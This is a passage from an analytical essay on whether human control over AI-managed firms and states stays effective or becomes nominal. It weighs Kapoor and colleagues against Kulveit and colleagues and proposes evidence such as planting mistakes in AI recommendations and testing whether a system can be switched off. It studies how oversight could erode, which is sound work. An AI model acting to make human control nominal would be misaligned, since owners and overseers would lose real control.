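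Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position after a year of rapid progress. They now stress that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Strategy is also open-ended, so this is some reason to expect people to keep deciding it for now. It is a weaker reason to expect them to do so permanently, because automated mathematics moved quickly from filling in details to solving famous problems.

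Kapoor and colleagues also recommend reforming institutions that slow down AI's benefits, which could weaken human control. Their example is drug testing. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years, so they ask how to make testing faster. Some of that delay is waste, but some is the time in which doctors, patients and regulators find out whether a drug works and decide whether to allow it. Removing the delay without keeping those decisions would help patients sooner, but it would also remove a point at which people have effective control.

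### Evidence that would favour each view

| What to observe | If control is becoming nominal | If control remains effective |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with strict human oversight | They lose business to firms with less | They keep up, because they avoid costly errors |
| Mistakes planted in AI recommendations | Managers approve most of them | Managers catch most of them |
| A change in the owner's aims | The firm behaves much as before | The firm's behaviour changes to match |
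| Switching the system off for a week | The loss ruins the firm | The firm can bear the loss |
| Trade between automated firms | A growing share serves no human customer | Nearly all of it leads back to what people want |
| States that live on taxes from AI | They cut rights and services for people without work | They go on responding to voters |

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures including the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and how much money AI spends unsupervised. Both would be useful, but neither measures whether an owner could take a decision back.

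The share of AI decisions that people reverse is easier to collect but easy to misread. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them bad, and a careful manager catches 15, so she reverses 1.5% of the total. If a better system makes only two bad recommendations in 1,000, the same manager will reverse one or two, and her record will look almost the same as that of a manager who approves everything. Planting mistakes would reveal the difference, because she would still catch about three quarters of them.

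Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission request but reject many of the plans, which suggests that they still direct the work, though they have mostly stopped checking the details. This is some of the best evidence against the view that human direction is already nominal, at least in programming. If users came to approve nearly every plan too, the reason might be that the plans had improved. The test would be whether users still noticed when a plan ignored what they had asked for.

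The test of whether a system can be switched off must specify who would do it. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and survive the loss. The owner of the chair firm could not stop using her AI manager once her rivals had one, because her customers would go elsewhere. If a law made every chair firm keep its workshops open, prices would rise and she could afford to keep hers. The legislature would then have effective control, and customers would pay for it.

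Countries also compete, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those that give up the economic benefits of AI to lose influence to those that don't. If a country required human decisions at real cost to its companies, and kept the rule for a decade while its rivals had none, that would be especially strong evidence against their argument.
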